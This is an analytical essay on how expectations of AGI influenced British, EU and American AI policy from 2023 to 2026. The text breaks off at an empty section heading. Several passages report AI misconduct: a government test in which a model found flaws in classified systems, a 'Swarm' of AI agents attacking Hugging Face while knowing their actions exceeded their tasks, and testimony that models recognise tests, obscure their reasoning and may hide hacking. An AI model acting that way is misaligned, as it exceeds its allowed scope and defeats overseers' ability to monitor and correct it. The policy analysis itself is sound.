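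The language became much stronger on November 30. Burnham told the Liaison Committee, in which senior MPs question the prime minister, that humans had to remain in control of AI. He warned of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls this "a dangerous tipping point" but doesn't mention AGI.

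Burnham was unusually open about his sources. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis on Saturday, November 28. The next day the institute's directors warned him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that if development continued as it was, AI might outrun people's "ability to oversee and control" it. Burnham read this passage to the committee and, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), said his intervention had come from conversations with the laboratories, the institute and other leaders.

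The letter was more cautious than some of the coverage. Its directors described themselves as "highly uncertain", including about whether AI could build better AI without people. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributes to the letter the claim that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those words are Burnham's own comment after he finished reading the passage aloud.

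The letter probably didn't cause the speech. The day after the letter was dated, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, four principles for an international agreement and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20. Governments don't usually prepare that much in a day. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and Byrne points out that a parliamentary report published a fortnight earlier contained many of the same principles. Britain would almost certainly have launched some AI initiative without the letter. The institute may well have influenced the initiative through earlier briefings, which would be the documents to look for.

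Burnham also had evidence unrelated to AI escaping human control. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, and an attack had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. These are ordinary security problems caused by criminals or hostile states. A minister who considered AGI impossible could have supported the cyber measures, and probably the rules on reporting incidents.

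His warning about self-improving AI is harder for anyone outside the companies to check. The institute can test a finished model, but Anthropic and OpenAI know best how much AI speeds up their own research. Byrne complained at the hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. The institute's view on this question may not be independent of the company heads' view.

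Both also had something to gain. Burnham offered other countries the institute's expertise and asked it to draft international standards. One of the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete, had been Sunak's AI adviser in 2023. Company heads who ask for intervention may hope to shape the rules. But people promoting themselves don't usually hedge as the letter did, and the company heads were warning about their own products.

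| Step | Reference to AGI or loss of control | Other reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taskforce funding, April 2023 | Not prominent | Growth, public services, competitiveness |
| Sunak and company heads, May 2023 | "Existential threats" | National security, benefits of AI |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm, problems of control | Prestige |
| New name for the institute, February 2025 | Not prominent | Security, growth |
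| Burnham at the UN, September 2026 | Rules for frontier AI | Britain's influence |
| Burnham and the MPs, November 2026 | Self-improving AI, loss of control | Cyber-attacks, health, productivity |

Fear of losing control comes up when the subject is the companies' newest systems, and almost disappears when ministers are explaining spending or reorganisation. The institute is what lasted through three and a half years and two changes of prime minister. Burnham credited Sunak, who is from a rival party, with founding it.

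It is unclear what Burnham's UN speech in September will achieve. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the support of the US and China. Hours before Burnham spoke, Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence".

### One sentence in a budget speech

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took an early interest in the dangers of AI. In September 2023 she quoted that spring's statement on the risk of extinction from AI to the European Parliament. According to VOV World's *EU chief wants global expert panel on AI*, she also asked for an international panel to assess AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the one that reviews climate science.

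On February 11, 2025, von der Leyen told the AI summit in Paris, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She didn't name the people who expected this.

By May 20, 2025, the European Commission had adopted the expectation that AI would soon approach human reasoning. In the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she said that during negotiations on the current budget "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She was arguing for a more flexible EU budget, and used AI as an example of how quickly plans go out of date.

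The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission what the sentence was based on. After a process the campaigners describe as lengthy, the Commission supplied its sources, which were reportedly statements by the company leaders Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) recounts the request and the disclosure, and *La Commissione europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (L'Indipendente, 2025) links to the reply on the council's website.

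On November 10 the council published an open letter of protest with 73 signatories, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Within a week the letter had more than 200. A Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), reproduces part of the letter, in which the signatories call the executives' forecasts "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and say that repeating them damages Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge. They asked von der Leyen to retract the sentence and seek impartial evidence.

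The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. A spokesperson told RTÉ (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*) that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios. The reply is partly right, because AI can "approach" human reasoning without reaching it, a difference some summaries of the dispute missed. But "we expect this to happen" is a prediction, and preparing for several scenarios doesn't require choosing one.

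This is very strong evidence for the promotion explanation, at least for one sentence. The Commission itself identified the forecast's three sources, and all of them had a financial interest in it. They also weren't fully independent of one another, since Huang's company sells the chips that much of the industry runs on.

The disclosure doesn't seem to establish who wrote the sentence or when. Officials answering a request months later may list whatever best supports the sentence, including material its author never read. The Paris speech suggests that the forecast was already circulating in von der Leyen's office in February. A dated draft with the executives' statements attached would provide the missing evidence.

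The Commission's older figure, 2050, is close to 2047, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers for when machines would outperform people at every task. If the older figure came from a survey of that kind, the Commission was comparing researchers' forecasts with company leaders' statements, and part of the apparent leap of more than two decades would come from the change of source.

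It's hard to find a decision that depended on the sentence. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine had already upset the current budget, so the Commission would surely have asked for flexibility anyway. Von der Leyen had announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI at the Paris summit, three months before the budget speech. The expectation had also appeared in the Commission's AI Continent plan of April 2025, which described the next frontier models as "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane (2025) quote this passage in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. Kris Shrishak works for the council and signed the letter, so the article is part of the campaign, but the quotation shows that the speech wasn't an isolated slip.

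In *European AI FOMO*, Bieker and Nolan connect the Commission's recent retreat from its earlier approach to digital regulation with a fear of missing out on AI. They also mention geopolitical uncertainty and worries about competitiveness and security, any of which could have produced a similar retreat. A fear of missing out doesn't require a belief in AGI, only a belief that competitors are acting on its promise, as in van Lente's theory.

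### The prediction at the end of 2026

"Next year" was 2026, and the forecast has proved much more accurate than the letter's signatories expected. In mathematics and programming, the strongest systems now match or exceed human specialists on many hard problems. According to the British institute's letter, companies are using AI to build their next models, which seems to be speeding up development. "Approach human reasoning" fairly describes this progress, though someone who takes human reasoning to include everything an educated adult can do, such as learning a new job over several months, could more reasonably disagree.

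The signatories were right about where the forecast came from but mostly wrong to treat it as baseless. They had complained that the executives offered no "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove a forecast. The Commission was still careless, because it had apparently repeated the claim without checking it and would have repeated a false one just as easily.

### Who could check

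Much of the expectation in both cities came from company leaders. In London, Sunak met three of them in 2023 and Burnham telephoned two in 2026. In Brussels, officials relied on statements by two of the same leaders, Amodei and Altman, and by Huang.

The cases differ in what else the leaders had to go on. Burnham could ask a government institute with three years of its own test results, and its directors told him how unsure they were. The Commission could have asked its AI Office, which had technical staff, or its Scientific Advice Mechanism, which brings in experts nominated by Europe's academies. The Mechanism had advised it on the use of AI in science a year before the budget speech, according to acatech's *We need A new European institute for AI in science* (2024). Press accounts of the disclosure mention neither body. Checking would have taken little effort, but perhaps nobody thought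 one line in a budget speech needed it. Lawmaking in democracies follows established, formal procedures, as Ruschemeier (2026) notes in *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, but speeches don't have to.

The expectation of AGI had more effect in London, where it led to an institute, a summit and eventually a Cabinet committee. In Brussels it mostly reinforced plans the Commission already had. By June 2026 the Commission's concern was more practical. US authorities had forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models, and von der Leyen told G7 and technology leaders, including Amodei, that Europe and America needed to be "strong partners in AI", according to The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026).

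London may also look better because fewer of its papers are public. Campaigners in Ireland kept asking about one sentence by von der Leyen until they got an answer. Nobody seems to have published a similar inquiry into Sunak's meeting with the company heads in May 2023, where "existential threats" came up before Britain had an institute to consult. Somebody could request the briefing for that meeting, the notes of Burnham's calls to Amodei and Hassabis, and the earlier drafts of his statement. British officials can withhold papers on policy development, but they have to weigh the public interest in releasing them. The papers from 2023 should by now be the easier ones to get.

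## Case history from Washington

American officials heard about AGI from many of the same people as officials in London and Brussels, but they used the expectation of AGI to justify contradictory policies. Between 2023 and 2026, these included limits on chip exports, a rush to build data centres, an attempt to stop states from regulating AI, and a bill to ban superintelligence. Each change of course has four possible explanations: a demonstration of what AI could do, a warning from someone who seemed to know, fear of a rival power (nearly always China), or an election.

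### A dinner, a hearing and an order

On May 15, 2023, Sam Altman demonstrated ChatGPT to about 60 members of the House of Representatives over dinner. According to CNBC, the hosts were Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican. Lieu became one of the keenest advocates of AI regulation in Congress, but Johnson, who became Speaker that October, showed little sign three years later of wanting a broad AI law.

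Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee the next day. He warned that if AI went wrong it could go "quite wrong", and he proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had opened the hearing with a recording of software imitating his voice, reading a statement written by ChatGPT. Blumenthal later quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs.

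There is little sign of AGI expectations in that exchange. Several senators said Congress had acted too late on social media and shouldn't repeat the mistake. That regret and ChatGPT itself explain the hearing better than any forecast does.

President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests, and it listed models that evade human control among the dangers. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard cloned voices. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, which Reed said gave him more to worry about. Most of these examples showed AI's ability to produce fakes, which falls far short of general intelligence. Donald Trump revoked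 the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The election explains the reversal, as AI had not become any less impressive.

### The race with China

The Biden administration first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on October 7, 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. Its stated reasons were China's military and China's surveillance of its own citizens. The expectation of AGI that spread from 2023 therefore can't have caused the original policy, though it may have helped to justify the later, tighter versions.

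Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most influential case for treating AGI as a contest with China. OpenAI had fired him in the spring of 2024, and that June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about 165 pages long. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a bright high-school student. He estimated that the computing power used for training was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms added another threefold, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold. If this continued, he argued, another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would follow by 2027, which made AGI by then "strikingly plausible". He thought AI systems could then take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence.

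Aschenbrenner concluded that AI companies had to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, that America had to build vast computing clusters, and that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running its own AGI project. The weakest step in his argument is the comparison of AI models with schoolchildren. The growth in computing power can be measured, but how much intelligence each tenfold increase adds is a judgement. He also had money at stake, because he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

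In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress had set up the commission in 2000 to study the security risks of trade with China, so its members were likely to see AGI as a race with China. There's no public evidence that they took the idea from Aschenbrenner, and the Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison for Americans to make. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, also advised the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, and this gives the promotion explanation some support.

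Specialists were less keen on a Manhattan Project for AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a forum of about 80 people in the Capitol in September 2025, where scepticism about the idea was a recurring theme. Participants noted that China was putting more effort into spreading AI through its existing industries than into a breakthrough. The Future of Life Institute funded the event, so the guest list may have leaned towards caution.

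Congress never created the programme. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But the mission's purpose is to give scientists AI tools and government data rather than to develop AGI, which had been the goal of the proposed programme.

### What the White House adviser knew

In March 2025 Ezra Klein of The New York Times interviewed Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser. Klein said that people from AI companies and from government kept telling him AGI was about to arrive. The episode's title, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, went further than Buchanan did. He doubted that a system able to do almost any mental task would arrive within about four years, although he expected something close to it.

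Klein asked what the government should do if such a technology was two or three years away, and complained that at this point "things get a little hazy". Buchanan replied that there was no contradiction in expecting transformative AI soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He called chip controls "robustly good" because they gained time, and said the administration had built institutions such as the AI Safety Institute for its successors to use.

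This is a fair defence of acting cautiously under uncertainty. It also shows how little policy followed from the expectation of AGI. The measure Buchanan defended most firmly was older than ChatGPT, and Klein pointed out that nearly everything asked of the companies had been voluntary. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* noted that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, then asked, "But what does that mean?" Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, thought Klein was far too certain that AGI was imminent, but agreed that it would matter a great deal when it came.

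In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell warned that people could use the expectation of AGI to justify dismantling the government. DOGE was Elon Musk's project to cut the federal workforce and budget. Someone who expects machines to outperform Nobel laureates soon may see little reason to keep expensive agencies that fund human scientists. When Farrell suggested to someone close to DOGE that destroying the government's ability to make decisions would harm America, the person replied, in Farrell's paraphrase, that it didn't matter because we would have AGI by late 2026.

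This account rests on a single conversation with an unnamed person who had no formal role. Farrell later made a more modest claim. *AI as Social Technology*, which he wrote with the statistician Cosma Shalizi, describes AGI as "seemingly one influence" on the cuts. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, on his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he adds that there were many overlapping causes, and that he would be startled if Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, had been reading the technologists' manifestos. Republicans had wanted a smaller federal government for decades, so they hardly needed AGI as a reason for the cuts. The logic still matters because the person near DOGE was happy to see institutions go, while Buchanan, who shared the same forecast, wanted to build them.

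### A scenario with a reader in the White House

*AI 2027* is one of the few texts about AGI with a known reader at the top of government. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company automates its own AI research, China steals its best model, and the US government has to choose between racing ahead and slowing down. Lindsay, who treats it as science fiction, writes that safety rules in the "Slowdown" ending lead to an AGI that is "unimaginably amazing in almost every way", while the "Race" ending has AI dominating the galaxy.

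In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read the paper and was worried about the subject. Douthat asked whether America should pause if AI got out of hand. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. He had grasped the paper's central dilemma but did not draw the conclusion it was meant to encourage, and the administration's policy didn't visibly change.

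### One expectation, several policies

A forecast that AGI is near supports a particular policy only when combined with a belief about who will build AGI or what it will do. Most of the resulting policies also had supporters whose reasons didn't depend on any view about AGI.

| Policy | Belief added to "AGI is near" | Reason that doesn't depend on AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip export controls | China must not get there first | Advanced chips help any modern military |
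| Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project | America needs the most computing power | Ordinary AI products need data centres too |
| Ten-year bar on state AI laws | State rules would slow American companies down | Companies dislike complying with 50 sets of rules |
| Pause, or ban on superintelligence | Nobody would be able to control it | Lost jobs and distrust of AI companies |

The expectation of rapid AI progress could also work against the ten-year bar on state AI laws, because a long freeze looks more reckless to people who expect AI to improve quickly. The House passed the bar by a single vote in May 2025, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene then said she hadn't known it was in the bill, and that nobody could tell what AI would be capable of in ten years. Dario Amodei made a similar argument in The New York Times, writing that ten years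 was far too long when AI might change the world within two.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar. Senators could vote for removal without expecting AGI. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, for example, whose opposition helped sink a compromise, was mainly concerned with protecting children and musicians.

The AI Now Institute thinks the promise of AGI consistently favours the companies in such debates. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", since a machine that could solve any problem would seem to outrank every other priority. Eric Schmidt, for example, dismissed the climate impact of data centres on the grounds that AGI had the best chance of fixing the climate. AGI also seems inevitable, because if one company doesn't build it another will, and this gives governments an excuse to leave existing systems alone. The promise of AGI also makes technologists, rather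 than nurses and parents, the default experts on medicine or schooling. The institute thinks warnings of extinction make these problems worse by making flawed systems look all-powerful, encouraging a race with China and reducing the debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down.

The argument fits Stargate and the commission's proposal well. It also has a precedent from the 1980s, when fear of Japan helped persuade the Reagan administration to spend a billion dollars on an ambitious AI programme that failed to meet its own goals. The argument fits chip controls less well, because they began before the surge of interest in AGI and because Nvidia, the company that has gained most from the AI boom, lost a great deal of business in China as a result of them.

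Many people who expect AGI, however, want much stricter rules than AI Now's opponents in industry would accept. In Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, the journalist Garrison Lovely describes a debate with three sides, two of which believe in AGI. One thinks it may be very dangerous, and the other wants to reach it as fast as possible without regulation. Some believers also prefer to wait before regulating, because rules written before anyone knows how the systems will work could lock in the wrong approach. AI Now could answer that data centres get built while strict bills die in committee. That answer can be tested against what governments do, and 2026 offered many examples.

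### Mythos and the classified systems

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described a private briefing from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. Rudd had told him that Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*, The Economist printed the remark on June 14, and about a week later it went viral as a claim that the model had "hacked the NSA". The journalist who wrote the original story then explained that the break-in was an authorised test.

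Even Warner's version may have been too strong. A US official told the Associated Press that the model had found weaknesses within hours, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). The official didn't say that Mythos had exploited them, which is harder than finding them. The public learned of the test from Warner, who was relaying a general's account of what other people had observed.

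Still, this was much better evidence than a company demonstration, because the government ran the test on its own networks. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Warner used the test to argue for faster testing of models before release, which is a sensible response whether or not AGI is near. Tom's Hardware presented Rudd's remark as helping to explain the US decision that month to block access to Anthropic's latest models. The test may have led to that decision, which was the toughest step Washington had yet taken against an AI company.

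More evidence emerged over the summer, including the break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July. About a thousand AI agents calling themselves the "Swarm" attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. These incidents are directly relevant to the claim that AI is dangerous, but less relevant to predicting when a system will be able to do most human work.

### The week of the warning

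On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him, and one, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years". Solender reports that by Friday, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action.

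They disagreed about what action to take. Lieu promoted a bill that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee, while Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress. Lieu's Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". The following week Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, jointly urged a slowdown. *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* (Oliphant, 2026) called this perhaps the strangest sight of all.

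Coxon's warning set off the rush, since no new demonstration came out that week. But many of the proposals already existed, and the warning mainly drew attention to them. Lieu and Moran had introduced their bill in July, and by mid-September members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

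Events in 2024 suggest that the warning wasn't enough by itself. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that year and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. That September, a Senate subcommittee heard from several former insiders, one of whom said AGI could be as little as three years away. Nothing like the rush of 2026 followed. By 2026 legislators had heard about Mythos and the summer's break-ins, which made a similar warning much easier to believe, and the midterm elections were eight weeks away.

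On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Speaking about the elections, Sanders told Wu (2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*) that "candidates have got to start talking about it now". Cappelletti (2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*) reports that current employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but that it was unlikely to pass.

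The bill's definition would be hard to enforce. Cappelletti describes it as covering any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", as well as any that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. AI is already better than nearly everyone at mathematics, so a court would have to decide how many other abilities a system must exceed humans in before the bill applies.

Republican leaders in both chambers showed no sign of urgency about any of this. The House had only four days left in session before the elections, and Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats spoke of AI as something to take up in 2027, when they hoped to be in charge.

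### Kokotajlo before the Senate

On September 30 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that officially covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Its chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, had long criticized technology companies, and the subcommittee probably held the hearing more because of his interest than because of its official subjects.

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028, a narrower forecast than a date for AGI. People would then be like a board of directors overseeing a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on the AI's own explanations of what it was doing.

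Kokotajlo gave three reasons why people might not notice if such systems were pursuing goals of their own. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence. Researchers are losing the ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. And models are becoming so good at hacking that they might hide what they have done. He cited the attack on Hugging Face as his example, saying that the AI agents knew their actions were outside their assigned tasks and went ahead anyway.

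He asked for much more openness from the companies, since OpenAI had let the testing organisation METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He also asked for a limit on the share of computing power that companies use for AI research. He estimated this share at about half for OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggested a limit of 10% as an example. That would cut their research computing by four-fifths and free 40% of their total capacity for customers and safety work.

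This proposal makes it hard to treat Kokotajlo as a promoter of the industry. Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said that month that the industry should slow its most advanced work. Kokotajlo said that if they meant it, progress towards automated research at their companies would measurably slow. His testimony drew on demonstrations as well as warnings, but senators had to take much of it on trust because the most important evidence was inside the companies.

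### From "hoax" to "Super Intelligence"

Trump's public position on AI seemed to vary widely that autumn. On September 14, six days after Coxon's post, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Later that month he met the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). On September 29 he signed an order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which the White House published the same day. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members.

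In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

The government's use of the term "Super Intelligence" is weak evidence that officials' beliefs have changed. The September order directed the executive branch to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The term therefore covers even software that sorts an agency's mail. Mentions of it in government documents will rise sharply in September 2026, whether or not officials' expectations have changed.

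Trump's concern about China hardly changed. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bessent told Axios "we cannot lose our lead to the Chinese" and criticised "alarmism without solutions" from AI leaders. Asked about executives who wanted regulation, he said, "Well, then they should slow down." He had a point, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so its leaders might sincerely want a rule for everyone. Fear of China also didn't fully determine policy. Bessent had discussed rogue AI agents with China's vice premier, and the administration planned to propose a system for warning China about serious incidents, days after Trump had said he didn't want a safety deal with Beijing.

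The task force is harder to explain. The company leaders' recent visit, the elections a month away, or the continuing pressure that followed Coxon's warning could each have been enough to prompt it. The task force also resembles a Federation of American Scientists proposal for an AI risk hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which Clayton's office runs. That resemblance proves little, because a president who wants a security official to coordinate something will often pick the director of national intelligence.

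The administration's actions were stricter than Trump's statements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the task force had given leading AI developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes a bill to license advanced models as, in effect, formalising the administration's existing approach, in which companies need approval before a release. Rivalry with China explains Trump's speeches fairly well, but the Mythos test and the summer's break-ins better explain the auditors and approvals, which are the kind of precautions security officials take after seeing what a system can do.

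### New bills after the election

Democrats won both chambers in November. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Sanders said AI had been a major campaign issue all over the country. By early December Congress had three serious bills on the most advanced AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

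Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strictest of the three bills. It would place government testers inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release, while the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

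The election best explains the timing of these bills, but not their contents. Kokotajlo and the company insiders had been warning about automated research, while voters who distrust AI companies hadn't asked for limits on it. Representative Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, suspects that technology executives influenced the bills instead. After Amodei promised to campaign for strong guardrails, Massie complained that such executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them.

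Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, which would be quick, those provisions would start in December 2028. Kokotajlo thinks there's an even chance that companies will have automated AI research by then. A legislator who fully shared his forecast would probably want the main provisions to start sooner.

### What became law

The federal record looks very different once talk and action are apart.

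| Measure | Outcome by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Pentagon committee on AGI | Law since December 2025 |
| Take It Down Act, on intimate images published without consent | Law since May 2025 |
| Chip export controls | In force since 2022, with many changes |
| Biden's order on AI safety | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Super Intelligence Force and its deadline for auditors | Executive action, which a president can reverse |
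| Ten-year bar on state AI laws | Passed the House, removed by the Senate |
| Manhattan Project for AGI | Only proposed |
| "Kill switch" bill | Only proposed |
| Ban on superintelligence, with a pause | Only proposed |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | Only proposed |

Congress's clearest mention of AGI in law, over three and a half years of hearings and warnings, was an order to form a committee and write a report. The executive branch did more, but mainly through powers it already had.

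Some critics say that talk of AGI distracts people from present harms, and this criticism extends to laws. Hanna and Bender contrast the promise of AGI with attention to "the here and now". AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is milder. It takes long-term risks seriously, but objects that AGI receives "outsized attention" while models that are already highly capable need governing.

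On federal law, the table gives this charge little support. The Take It Down Act addresses a present harm by making it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including images made with AI, and by requiring websites to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Congress passed it almost unanimously while interest in AGI was high. In September 2026, when alarm about extinction was at its height, the AI bill that Johnson chose for a vote was about data centres.

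Other bills on present harms stalled, but such bills had been stalling for years. A broad privacy bill cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and never reached a vote of the full House. Bills on copyright and on kill switches were both still pending at the end of 2026. If attention to AGI had been displacing attention to present harms, the AGI bills should have been passing. Talk of AGI may still have taken up hearings and staff time, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

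The race with China has threatened laws on present harms more than fear of extinction has. In December 2025, after Congress had refused to override state AI laws, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. His order cited a race with adversaries and singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms. The people most worried about superintelligence have mostly sided with the states, and none of the three bills of December 2026 would override stronger state laws.

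## How the expectations compare with what AI went on to do

People who call an expectation hype are claiming that someone promoted it beyond what the evidence supported. Readers can check this claim against what people knew when they made the forecast and against what happened next. The two checks can give different answers, because the strength of the evidence behind a forecast doesn't determine whether it comes true.

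### The sceptics' case in 2025

In March 2025, Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, accused policymakers of basing their plans on AI companies' promises despite widespread doubt among scientists. The main evidence was a survey of 475 AI researchers by a scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of these researchers, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

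The 76% doesn't quite support the article's title. AAAI asked whether a method would work, and a researcher who expected a new idea to deliver AGI by 2029 could have agreed with the majority. It's also hard to say whether later progress has proved the majority wrong. AI companies have kept training larger models on more data, but have also relied on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), giving models more time to work through a problem, and software that lets them act as agents. All of these existed in early 2025, so some people would call the result scaling. Others would say the newer techniques supplied what the researchers thought was missing.

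Much of the sceptics' case didn't depend on when AGI would arrive. Salvaggio, for example, objected to the concept itself, and faster progress doesn't answer that objection. In Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, Salvaggio noted, the meaning of AGI shifted from "doing basically anything a human being could do behind a computer" to systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, a description Salvaggio said a calculator would meet.

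Hanna and Bender were more concerned with who benefits. They called claims about AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract", and cited California's governor, Gavin Newsom, suggesting that AI could solve traffic problems and homelessness. Salvaggio similarly warned that governments might put off hard decisions in the hope that AGI would make them unnecessary. Politicians can misuse a company's promise in this way even if the company keeps it. But Hanna and Bender also made a claim about what chatbots can do. They described them as proficient at one thing, such as predicting words from other words, and that description now looks wrong.

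### Scoring 18 months of forecasts

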